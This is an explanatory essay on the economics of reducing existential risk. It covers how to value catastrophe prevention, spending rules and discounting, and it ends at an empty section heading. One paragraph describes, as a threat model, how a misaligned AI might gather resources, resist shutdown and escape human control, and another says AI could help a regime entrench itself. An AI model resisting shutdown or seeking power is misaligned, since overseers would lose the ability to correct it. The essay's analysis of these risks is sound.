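# Economic frameworks for reducing existential risk from nuclear war, climate change, totalitarianism and advanced AI

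## The four threats and why markets and governments underinvest in preventing them

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects, for example by establishing a regime that nobody can ever remove. Economists who study existential risk ask how much a society should give up to make such an event less likely, and why societies tend to give up less than that. Most of their tools come from economic research on pollution, insurance, bargaining between rivals and goods that no seller can charge for. Economists developed these tools for events that happen often enough to count. The tools are harder to apply to nuclear war, climate change, totalitarian rule and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because the worst outcome of each has never happened and could happen only once.

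### Existential and global catastrophe

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, set the threshold at 5 billion deaths. An existential catastrophe permanently prevents recovery, so a collapse from which people rebuild after several thousand years is not existential. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) shaped much of the later discussion, lists three forms of existential catastrophe: extinction, a collapse without recovery, and a dystopia without escape.

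The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that nobody understands societies well enough to know which disasters they would recover from. They add that the word "dystopia" assumes a view about which futures are worth having, so they would study extinction separately from that question. Their objection probably doesn't rule out permanent totalitarian rule, since they also suggest starting with dystopias that most moral outlooks would reject. Everyday usage is looser still. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" from AI means extinction to some people and the fall of civilisation or a loss of human control to others.

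### How each threat could become existential

SIPRI estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, and it expects the long decline in that number to reverse. The worldwide danger comes mainly from burning cities, which could send soot into the stratosphere for years, dimming the sun and ruining harvests in countries that took no part in the war. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found large uncertainty at every step in this process, including how much of a modern city would burn and how high the smoke would rise. Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) reports that scientists remain divided. Shulman and Thornley still expect a full exchange between the United States and Russia to kill billions. But Ord said in his February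 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited* that he knew of no scientific pathway from a war with existing arsenals to extinction. Such a war would become existential if the survivors never rebuilt.

The existential danger from climate change is warming far beyond the central forecasts. Much of this risk depended on climate sensitivity, roughly the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. For decades scientists gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, which left about a 1 in 6 chance of something higher. The UN's climate panel has since narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C and puts the chance that sensitivity is below 5°C at 95 percent. Ord adds that emissions are running well below the worst of the standard scenarios. Cremer and Kemp think it is a mistake to ask whether warming alone would kill everyone, because in their view it does its damage by weakening societies that must also cope with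 other shocks.

Totalitarianism is an existential threat because a regime that nobody can remove destroys humanity's future without killing everyone. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by a careers-advice organisation, describes three steps to this outcome: a totalitarian regime emerges, comes to dominate much of the world, and makes itself permanent. So far, foreign armies, domestic resistance or the death of a leader have always interrupted the last step. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib in 2005, identified succession as the key to how long a regime lasts. Advanced AI might remove all three obstacles by giving one state a decisive military lead, finding dissidents early, and carrying out a dead ruler's instructions indefinitely.

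Advanced AI is also a threat in its own right. Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, gave the usual account in a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Even without malice, a system could be dangerous if it pursued an objective that differs from what people want, and did so competently enough that correction came too late. Many different goals would give such a system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. People could also lose control gradually by handing over one decision after another. Some researchers think the danger is close. In September 2026, Paul Christiano of the AI company Anthropic warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

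### Ord's estimates of 2020

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI whose aims depart from human ones. Ord gave no separate figure for totalitarianism. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* explains that dystopias share a category with nanotechnology, aliens and a few other dangers, and that Ord put the risk from the whole category at about 1 in 50. The total for all risks, including engineered pandemics, was 1 in 6. Journalists often report that total as the chance of extinction, as Leigh does early in the lecture, but it also includes dystopias. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within the century at about 5 percent, fifty times the figure for a nuclear war that ends humanity's prospects.

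80,000 Hours estimated the risk of lasting totalitarianism at roughly 0.3 percent by multiplying a 25 percent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible within about a century, a 25 percent chance that somebody then tries it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. Caplan, at Econlib (2008), gave a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more, or about half a percent per century if the risk is spread evenly. The two results are close, but both are guesses, and they describe somewhat different events.

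All of these numbers are judgements rather than observed frequencies because, as Shulman and Thornley point out, no catastrophe on this scale has ever occurred. Estimators rely on near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical extrapolation and trends in technology. Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments also produce judgements, pooled from many people. Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questions whether anyone can know even the order of magnitude. In 2024 Ord thought that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen and the picture for AI was mixed, but he gave no new numbers. The 2020 figures are best read as a starting point, good enough to show that the threats differ greatly in size.

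### A future that stops

Economists usually measure a society's welfare by adding up the wellbeing, or utility, of each year, with later years marked down at a discount rate. The Australian Treasury lecture adds one term to the standard formula:

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · u(c(t)) · S(t) dt

Here c(t) is consumption at time t, u is the utility people get from it, ρ is the discount rate, and E is an average over everything that might happen. The survival term S(t) equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 from extinction onwards.

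A recession or an ordinary war lowers c for some years, after which output recovers and the rest of the sum changes little, whereas extinction allows no recovery. Suppose utility is 1 in every normal year and the discount rate ρ is 2 percent, so the whole future is worth 50. A recession that reduces utility by a tenth for five years lowers that total by about 0.5, and a war that halves utility for ten years lowers it by about 4.5. Extinction now would remove all 50, so a 1 percent chance of it has the same expected loss as the certain recession. These figures depend heavily on ρ. At 5 percent, the whole future is worth only 20.

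Under permanent tyranny, the formula's survival term stays at 1, but utility falls and never recovers. If utility fell by half, the loss in the same example would be 25. If life under the regime were worth nothing to the people living it, the loss would equal that of extinction, and if their lives were worse than nothing, it would be greater.

### Externalities, public goods and two games

Although so much is at stake, people spend too little to protect it, in large part because whoever pays receives only a small share of the benefit.

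An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in the decision. The owner of a coal-fired power station pays for the coal but not for the warming it causes. The owners of a company that builds a dangerous AI system would die along with everyone else, but they still weigh only a handful of lives when eight billion are at risk. Safety research, by contrast, benefits rivals, who can use the results for free, so the company that paid for it captures only part of its value.

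A public good is something that nobody can be excluded from using and that one person's use does not diminish. A lower chance of extinction fits this definition. Nobody can sell it to one country and withhold it from another, which invites free riding (enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it).

A country with 4 percent of the world's people, about the share of the United States, would receive 4 from a measure whose benefit of 100 is spread evenly across everyone. If the measure costs the country 10, its government declines, and the world forgoes a net gain of 90. If 25 such countries made up the whole world and each took a measure of this kind, each would pay 10 and receive 100. But each would do even better by leaving the work to the other 24. Free riding does not stop all provision, since if the measure benefited the world by 300, the country's share would be 12 and it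 would go ahead alone.

We can describe the difficulty more precisely with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own choice. Suppose that countries A and B can each pay 10 for a safeguard, and that each safeguard is worth 8 to A and 8 to B. The tables list A's result first.

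Prisoner's dilemma: each safeguard works on its own

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 6, 6 | −2, 8 |
| **A does not pay** | 8, −2 | 0, 0 |

Each side gains 2 by not paying, whatever the other does. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore the bottom right corner, where neither pays and both get 0, although both would get 6 if both paid. Promises do not help, because each side gains by breaking them. A penalty of more than 2 on whoever fails to pay would solve the problem.

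Now suppose the safeguards work only if both countries have them, and that together they are worth 16 to each country.

Coordination game: the safeguards work only together

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 6, 6 | −10, 0 |
| **A does not pay** | 0, −10 | 0, 0 |

This game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both pay and one in which neither does. A wants to pay if it is sure that B will, but doubt can stop it, because A expects to gain from paying only if it thinks B is more than 62.5 percent likely to pay. Reassurance, such as inspections or a public commitment, may be enough here, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs.

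Within a country, the state usually pays for the public good by taxing everyone. No such authority exists above states, and creating one would bring its own danger. At Econlib (2008), Caplan warned those who want the world to unite against threats to humanity that "unification itself is the greater threat", because a world government could turn totalitarian with no rival left to check it.

### Leigh's account of the gap

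In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh attributes underinvestment to five forces, one of which is free riding between countries. In Leigh's account, an extra unit of effort to reduce the danger benefits society more than it benefits whoever makes it. The chance of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability (A) and falls with the stock of defensive capacity (D), so mitigation can work by slowing the growth of A or by building up D. In both cases the costs are immediate and fall on identifiable people, while the benefits come late and are spread over everybody.

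The people with the most to lose from extinction are mostly not yet born. They cannot vote, buy insurance, sue for damages or pay the living to be careful, so their interests count only as far as people alive today choose to count them. Leigh concedes that this argument depends on a moral premise. It needs the total view, which holds that additional worthwhile lives make the world better. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. Someone who holds that view can drop this argument from the list and keep the other four.

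Incentives to innovate are also distorted. A company that builds a more capable AI model earns profits, and a state that does so gains an advantage over its rivals. Work on defence pays less well because much of its value goes to competitors and later generations. Economies therefore produce too much A relative to D. In Leigh's comparison, they are better at inventing the rifle than the gun safe. The argument fits AI and biotechnology best. It fits climate change less well, because the harm there comes largely from burning more of an old fuel.

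Uncertainty about the odds of extinction makes the problem worse. Insurers can use long records to price the risk of a house fire, which strikes about 1 home in 300 each year, but the records for extinction are thin. Leigh worries that policymakers may underestimate the risk. They could also overestimate it, since thin evidence alone does not favour either error. Leigh is more concerned about underestimates because nobody can learn from a fatal one and try again. That is a good reason for caution, but overestimates can also do harm. Caplan fears that exaggerated alarm will lead countries to give up too much power.

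Political incentives are the last of the five reasons. Voters notice a government's response to a disaster more than its success in preventing one, so governments get less credit for prevention. Governments had ample warning from outbreaks of SARS, MERS and Ebola, yet in early 2020 many rich countries lacked protective equipment and testing capacity for COVID-19. Voters have little reason to correct this, because studying a remote danger takes time and one vote changes almost nothing, so attention to the problem is undersupplied in the same way as a public good.

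Leigh does not rank the five forces, but Shulman and Thornley give a reason to put considerable weight on the last. They argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if it counted only the benefits to its own living citizens. If they are right, neither neglect of the unborn nor free riding by other countries can explain the whole shortfall, because a government that served its present voters well would already spend more.

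## How much a lower chance of catastrophe is worth

Anyone who claims, as Shulman and Thornley do, that a government spends too little on preventing catastrophes has to put a monetary value on lowering the chance of one. Governments already do this for smaller dangers when they decide, for example, whether a safer road junction or a stricter limit on air pollution justifies its cost. Economists have applied the same method to nuclear war, pandemics and AI, but their results depend heavily on a few uncertain numbers.

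### The value of a statistical life

The method starts from willingness to pay, the most that a person or society would give up to obtain something. Suppose a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year pays $1,000 more than a similar but safer job, and this is just enough to attract workers. Among 10,000 people who take the job, one more will die each year on average, and together they receive an extra $10 million. Economists call this figure, which equals $1,000 divided by 1/10,000, the value of a statistical life. Despite the name, no worker has agreed to die for $10 million, and the figure only describes how people trade money against small changes in risk.

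Economists can infer how much people value safety from what they do, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work or what they spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. They can also ask people in surveys what they would pay to be safer. American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European agencies tend to use surveys. Wages are a good guide only if workers know the risks and could take other jobs, and survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

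*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies the method to a risk that everyone shares. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's economic output per person in the United States, which is about $85,000. The sum can reasonably exceed a year's output because it pays for a better chance of living another 40 years or so. If the danger is one or two decades away, people could spread the payment over that time, at roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

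Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. This shows that societies can make sacrifices on this scale, but Jones concedes that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. An earlier paper, *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* (Hall, Jones and Klenow, 2020), found that avoiding a mortality rate of 0.44 percent would be worth 28 percent of a year's consumption, and avoiding 0.81 percent would be worth 41 percent. The risk is 84 percent higher in the second case, but willingness to pay is only 46 percent higher. People who have already given up a quarter of their consumption feel each further cut more sharply, so multiplying $10 million by the risk overstates willingness to pay when the risk is large.

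### Jones's spending rule

The $100,000 is the value of removing a 1 percent risk entirely. In practice, money removes only part of a risk, so Jones builds a model to find the point at which further spending stops being worthwhile.

A typical person has income y, spends x on reducing the risk of extinction and consumes the rest, c = y − x. The risk, δ(x), falls as spending rises. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of the period. Anyone who survives goes on to enjoy the utility of the rest of their life, V, which the factor β marks down because it lies in the future. The person chooses x to make the following sum as large as possible:

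u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V

One more dollar of spending costs the utility that the dollar would have brought as consumption, u′(c). In return it lowers the risk by −δ′(x), and so raises the chance of enjoying V. At the best level of spending the two are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

Multiplying both sides by x, dividing them by u′(c) · c, and then multiplying and dividing the right-hand side by δ(x) gives Jones's rule:

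x / c = [−δ′(x) · x / δ(x)] × δ(x) × [β · V / (u′(c) · c)]

The left-hand side is spending relative to consumption. On the right, the first bracket measures the effectiveness of spending, as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones multiplies this by the risk itself and by the value of remaining life, counted in years of present consumption. American consumption was about $56,000 per person in 2023, so a $10 million life is worth around 180 years of it. For a rough answer Jones takes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent:

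0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones treats this as a lower bound because each input is meant to be cautious. The full model gives a much higher figure. In it, Jones assumes that the danger arrives after ten years, that no amount of money could remove half of the 1 percent risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Spending a year's GDP would therefore lower the risk only from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. These assumptions sound pessimistic, but the best policy is still to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. That adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which removes 1 − 0.5^1.58, or about two thirds, of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67 percent chance of extinction.

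The gap between 1.8 and 15.8 percent comes entirely from the effectiveness of spending. In the full model, a 1 percent rise in spending cuts the risk by 0.275 percent, more than 27 times the effect in the rough version. The other two inputs are lower, which narrows the gap. The remaining risk is 0.67 percent, and remaining life is worth less, about 102 years of consumption, partly because everyone is ten years older when the danger arrives and partly because people who have given up a sixth of their income are less willing to give up more. Multiplying the three inputs gives about 0.188, which is the ratio of the 15.8 percent spent to the 84.2 percent left for consumption.

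Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
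| The danger is 20 years away, not 10 | 10.2 |

Better technology can reduce the optimal amount of spending. If spending a year's GDP would remove four fifths of the removable risk, the optimal share falls to 12.5 percent because less money is enough to remove most of that risk.

In some cases the best policy is to spend nothing. Jones's baseline considers a 40-year-old who will have 30 years left when the danger arrives. Those years are worth about 120 years of consumption after discounting, and the removable risk is half a percent, so removing all of it would be worth about 0.6 of a year's GDP. Jones multiplies the 0.6 by 10, the number of years available, and by one half, the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. The result is 3, and the first dollar is worth spending as long as the result is above 1. It drops below 1 if the removable share of the risk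 is a fifth of its baseline value, if money is a fifth as effective, or if the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent.

To account for these uncertainties together, Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The risk varied between 0 and 2 percent, the share of it that could be removed between none and all, and the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. Spending at least 1 percent was best in 65.1 percent of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33.1 percent. Jones chose the ranges and treated every value within them as equally likely, so these percentages show how many combinations of assumptions lead to each answer, not how likely that answer is to be right. In slides from August 2025, Jones called a much smaller sum, $100 billion a year or a third of 1 percent of GDP, "straightforward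 to justify". That seems the safer conclusion to draw from the model.

### Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley list measures that the US government could take over ten years and ask whether the whole list would be worth its cost. For pandemics, the list includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. For nuclear war, it includes taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert and giving international inspectors more capacity. For AI, it is mainly research on safety and governance. They focus on these three dangers because they think reducing them is particularly cost-effective, and they treat climate change separately, as a case for cooperation between countries.

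They combine Ord's estimates of the risk from AI (10 percent), full-scale nuclear war (5 percent) and engineered pandemics (3 percent) to get a 17 percent chance of a global catastrophe within the century, or about 1.85 percent in a decade if the risk is constant. If such a catastrophe killed at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion, an average American would have about a 1 percent chance of dying in a catastrophe over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

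Shulman and Thornley expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by at least five ninths of that, or about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume the government pays the whole cost at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years. At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, the $1.27 trillion shrinks to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

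They chose most of these inputs to make the programme look worse than they think it is. With a cut of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit is over 20 times the cost. The cut in risk is the input that matters most, but they have no measurement of it. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and to accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 of every 1,000. On their cautious figures, the programme would break even at a cut of about 0.06 points, which leaves some room for error but not much.

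The case is stronger for some of the proposed measures than for the whole list. The itemised costs total about $320 billion, of which nuclear and AI measures make up at most $20 billion. Those measures alone would break even if they lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.003 percentage points, or 3 in 100,000. That is a small reduction, but Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the effects of the nuclear proposals, and a measure that raised the danger would not be worth funding at any price. Almost all the rest of the money goes to pandemic measures, which can be justified without assuming an unprecedented disaster. One estimate puts the American cost of COVID-19 at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost.

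### Whether the case needs future generations

About 80 percent of the American life-years the programme saves would belong to people already alive. Their share of the benefit, $517 billion, also exceeds the cost, so someone who gives no weight to future generations could still support the programme.

Shulman and Thornley go further and argue that governments should not base policy on longtermism, the view that the long-run future should be a central moral concern. Many longtermists hold that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. If a government accepted that premise, even a tiny fall in the risk of extinction would justify enormous sacrifices today. It might cut pensions and medical care, or pay scientists large salaries not to work on technologies that were only slightly dangerous, and voters would not put up with this for long.

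They also think that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and each one leaves less risk for the next to reduce. In their illustration, an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 percent. A measure that halves either chance removes half a percentage point if the government adopts it alone, but only a quarter of a point if the government has already halved the other chance. This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but the numbers are invented, so we can't use them to estimate how quickly the returns diminish.

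The two approaches do differ on some spending. Refuges in which a small group could survive and later rebuild would save few people now alive, but they could prevent a collapse from becoming permanent. Shulman and Thornley would fund them with the money citizens are willing to give for moral reasons. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually. A full-scale nuclear war is also far more likely than one that ends humanity's prospects, so a government trying to save present lives would give nuclear measures higher priority than would one that cares mainly about the distant future.

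### Discounting and the weight of future people

The 7 percent discount rate removes almost half of the programme's benefit over just ten years. At 3 percent, the $1.27 trillion would be worth about $945 billion today, and at 2 percent about $1.04 trillion. The choice of rate matters far more over longer periods. A benefit that arrives in a century keeps about a seventh of its value at 2 percent, but only 1/870 at 7 percent.

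Agencies discount future benefits because money can earn a return elsewhere and because people prefer to have good things sooner. The second reason is harder to justify when the benefit goes to someone else. A person's preference for a holiday this year rather than next does not show that a child born in 2126 matters less than one born today. A better reason to discount slightly, even if all generations count equally, is that future people may never exist. Jones suggests including other existential risks in the discount factor for this reason. For example, preventing an AI catastrophe in 2035 is worth a little less if a nuclear war might kill everyone in 2036.

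Jones's baseline gives future generations no weight. Another version adds a single future population the same size as the present one and values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, which triples what is at stake. The best level of spending on reducing risk rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. It less than doubles because each extra dollar removes less risk and the consumption it displaces is worth more. In the random simulations, the same change raises the average best level from 8.1 to 18.4 percent and lowers the share of runs where spending nothing is best from 33.1 to 15 percent.

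*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives every generation equal weight over the next 1.6 million years. It finds that halving all human-made extinction risk for one century would extend humanity's expected survival by 35 to 49 years, depending on which expert estimate of the risk is used. With a population of 8.4 billion, the gain is 296 to 412 billion years of life. These figures are safer to use than the paper's dollar totals, which differ between passages.

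The gain is less than 50 years, even with a horizon of 1.6 million years, because the calculation assumes that the hazard rate returns to its old level after the safer century and stays there. The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period if it has not happened before. If the rate is 0.1 percent a year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years. Halving it for a century raises the chance of surviving that century by a little under 5 percentage points, and 5 percent of 1,000 years is 50 years. With a rate ten times lower, the expected future would be ten times longer, but halving the rate would raise the chance of survival by only a tenth as much, so the gain would again be about 50 years.

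The same improvement in the odds is worth far more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 percent for a century and then falls to almost nothing, so that humanity lasts the full 1.6 million years if it survives that century. The improvement is then worth about 74,000 years. People who agree that all generations count equally can therefore disagree enormously about the value of safety today, depending on whether they expect the present dangers to pass.

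Calculations on this scale are also very sensitive to their assumptions. In *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, the expected years of life become infinite if the population grows by more than 0.1 percent a year. Discount rates above 0.0001 percent sometimes produce a negative benefit, which makes no sense. Treating all generations equally may be morally right, but it does not produce a budget that can be used in practice.

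### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

Jones compares a benefit with a cost, as do Shulman and Thornley. But Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several large catastrophes should not necessarily prevent each one whose prevention is worth more than it costs.

In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, consumption is 1 today and would also be 1 at a later date without catastrophes. Two catastrophes will strike before then unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. If society prevents neither, later consumption will be 1/4. Martin and Pindyck measure utility at each date as −1/c, where c is consumption, and add the utilities at the two dates without discounting. This formula has a coefficient of 2 for risk aversion, the degree to which a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it.

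If society does nothing, its welfare is −(1/1 + 1/0.25) = −5. Preventing one catastrophe for free would leave later consumption at a half and raise welfare to −(1/1 + 1/0.5) = −3. To find the most society would pay for this, suppose it gives up a share w of its consumption at both dates. Welfare is then −3/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 40 percent. Preventing both catastrophes for free would raise welfare to −2, and −2/(1 − w) equals −5 when w is 60 percent. Preventing either catastrophe alone is therefore worth 40 percent of consumption, but preventing both is worth 60 percent, which is less than the 80 percent from adding the two separate values.

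Suppose that preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption at both dates. Anyone who looked at each project separately would approve both, since 40 percent is more than 35 percent. But paying for both leaves only 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42 percent, of consumption.

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
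| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society does best by preventing exactly one of the two catastrophes, and it can be either one. Preventing both is better than doing nothing, but once society has chosen one project, adding the second makes it worse off. A society willing to give up 40 percent of what it has to prevent one catastrophe and 60 percent to prevent both would give up another 20 out of the 60 that remain. That is 33 percent of what it has left, which is less than the 35 percent the second project costs.

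Each danger also makes it more valuable to prevent the other. If only one catastrophe existed, preventing it would be worth 33 percent of consumption instead of 40. The other catastrophe makes people poorer in the future, when a further loss would hurt them more. This is consistent with Jones's point that other existential risks reduce the value of preventing an AI catastrophe, because he is considering risks that would leave no survivors.

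Martin and Pindyck extend the analysis to catastrophes that strike at random and can happen repeatedly. They convert benefits and costs into changes in utility, and find that benefits add while costs multiply. The score for a group of projects is (1 + the sum of the benefits) divided by the product of (1 + cost) for each project, and the best group has the highest score. In one of their examples, preventing one catastrophe has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, while preventing each of two smaller ones has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. Preventing the first alone scores 2/1.5 = 1.33, and preventing all three scores 3.2/2.34 = 1.37. Preventing only the two smaller ones is best, with a score of 2.2/1.56 = 1.41, so a government that started with the most valuable single project and worked down the list would miss the best choice.

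How much this matters depends on the scale of spending. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about $40 billion a year, roughly 0.14 percent of American GDP. Spending that little hardly changes how much people value their remaining income, so the programme can safely be judged by itself. But it would be a mistake to add Jones's 15.8 percent for AI to equivalent figures for nuclear war and climate change. The same problem can arise with many small projects. If preventing each of a long list of catastrophes is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent, society should prevent only 17 of them when risk aversion is 2, and only 6 when it is 4. The ordinary rule holds if risk aversion is 1, but Martin and Pindyck note that economists usually put it between 2 and 5.

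The catastrophes in Martin and Pindyck's original paper reduce consumption but kill nobody. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019), they use the value of a statistical life to include deaths, and find that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10 percent or more of annual consumption. An earlier draft, *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, explains that death takes away all of a person's utility, while lower consumption takes away only part of it. When deaths are included, more of the projects become large enough to affect one another's value.

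### From small personal risks to the death of everyone

The $1,000 that workers accept for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is evidence of how they value that risk. It is weaker evidence of how they would value a 1 percent risk, and weaker still for an event that kills everybody at once. Jones's model handles part of this problem, because people in it become less willing to pay as they grow poorer, but it still treats extinction as a very large number of separate deaths. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari questions whether the two are the same.

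Valuing a catastrophe as the sum of separate deaths may understate the value of preventing it. If everyone died, people would also lose their children and anything they hoped would outlast them. The way people die may matter too. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have each recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than on preventing accidental deaths, because cancer is a worse way to die. Shulman and Thornley suggest that the same applies to starvation in a nuclear winter.

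Actual government spending suggests a lower value. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion on defence against asteroids, which also threaten everyone, and that this lowered the chance of an asteroid killing the American population over ten years by about 12 in a million. In a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,000 lives on average, at about $0.75 million each. Jones's calculation uses $7.5 million, ten times as much, for a life with 30 years left. European governments, whose citizens are poorer and have values of a statistical life about half as high, also spend far less than Jones's method would recommend.

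Chevalier does not conclude that people are indifferent to extinction. In a 2023 survey, only 9 percent of Americans thought that NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. Spending may be low because the public finds tiny probabilities hard to judge, or because each country hopes that another will pay. If so, the asteroid figures show how governments behave but are little evidence of what safety is worth. They still give reason to doubt that any government will soon adopt a budget on Jones's scale. Chevalier adds that COVID-19 is a poor comparison in this respect, since people who stayed at home protected themselves first, while a country that prevents extinction protects its rivals as much as its own citizens.

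### What the money would buy

The effectiveness of spending is the least supported number in both calculations. Engineers can at least test asteroid deflection, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Nobody has a comparable test of how much a billion dollars lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe. Jones's assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk isn't based on data, and neither is Shulman and Thornley's assumed cut of 0.1 percentage points.

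It is also unclear what the money should pay for. Lashkari points out that most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how fast companies develop it, so safety spending is hard to separate from the choice of how much AI to build. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. The first claim is too strong, because researchers can also study how to control such systems. But if slowing down is an important part of the answer, the main cost would be lost growth rather than research spending. Jones's rule can count that loss as spending, much as Jones does with lost activity during COVID-19, but it would need a new estimate of effectiveness. Jones (2024) treats the trade-off between faster growth and extinction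 risk as a separate question.

The risk is also uncertain. Lashkari suggests that people may dislike unknown odds more than known ones. If so, averaging over a range from 0 to 2 percent would understate their willingness to pay. Averaging may also fail when extreme losses have no clear limit, which is the subject of Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem.

### Losses other than death

The value of a statistical life suits nuclear war best among the four threats, because most of the harm would come from deaths. It suits totalitarianism worst. Lashkari asks how Jones's framework would treat existential catastrophes that do not end in death, such as the concentration of political and economic power. Shulman and Thornley leave permanent dictatorship out of their calculation.

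One can adapt Jones's rule by replacing the value of remaining life with the part of it that a totalitarian regime would destroy. If life under the regime were half as good, the 180 years of consumption would become 90, and the rough answer of 1.8 percent would become 0.9 percent for the same risk and effectiveness. It is hard to tell whether the loss is a tenth, a half or nearly everything, because extra pay for dangerous work, which shows how much people value their safety, doesn't show how much they value their freedom.

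A deeper problem is that a calculation limited to living people ignores whether a totalitarian regime would be permanent. A 40-year-old who expects to live another 40 years loses the same amount whether the regime lasts for fifty years or for ever. The difference would affect only later generations, but it is what separates a terrible episode from an existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley's argument that the case for reducing risk does not depend on caring about future generations is therefore much less convincing for totalitarianism than for nuclear war or AI that kills. Counting those generations helps only if the discount rate is low. If a society's welfare would otherwise be constant, the years after the first fifty hold 37 percent of the future's total value at a rate of 2 percent, but only 3 percent at a rate of 7 percent.

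## Acting when the odds are unknown and the loss has no clear limit

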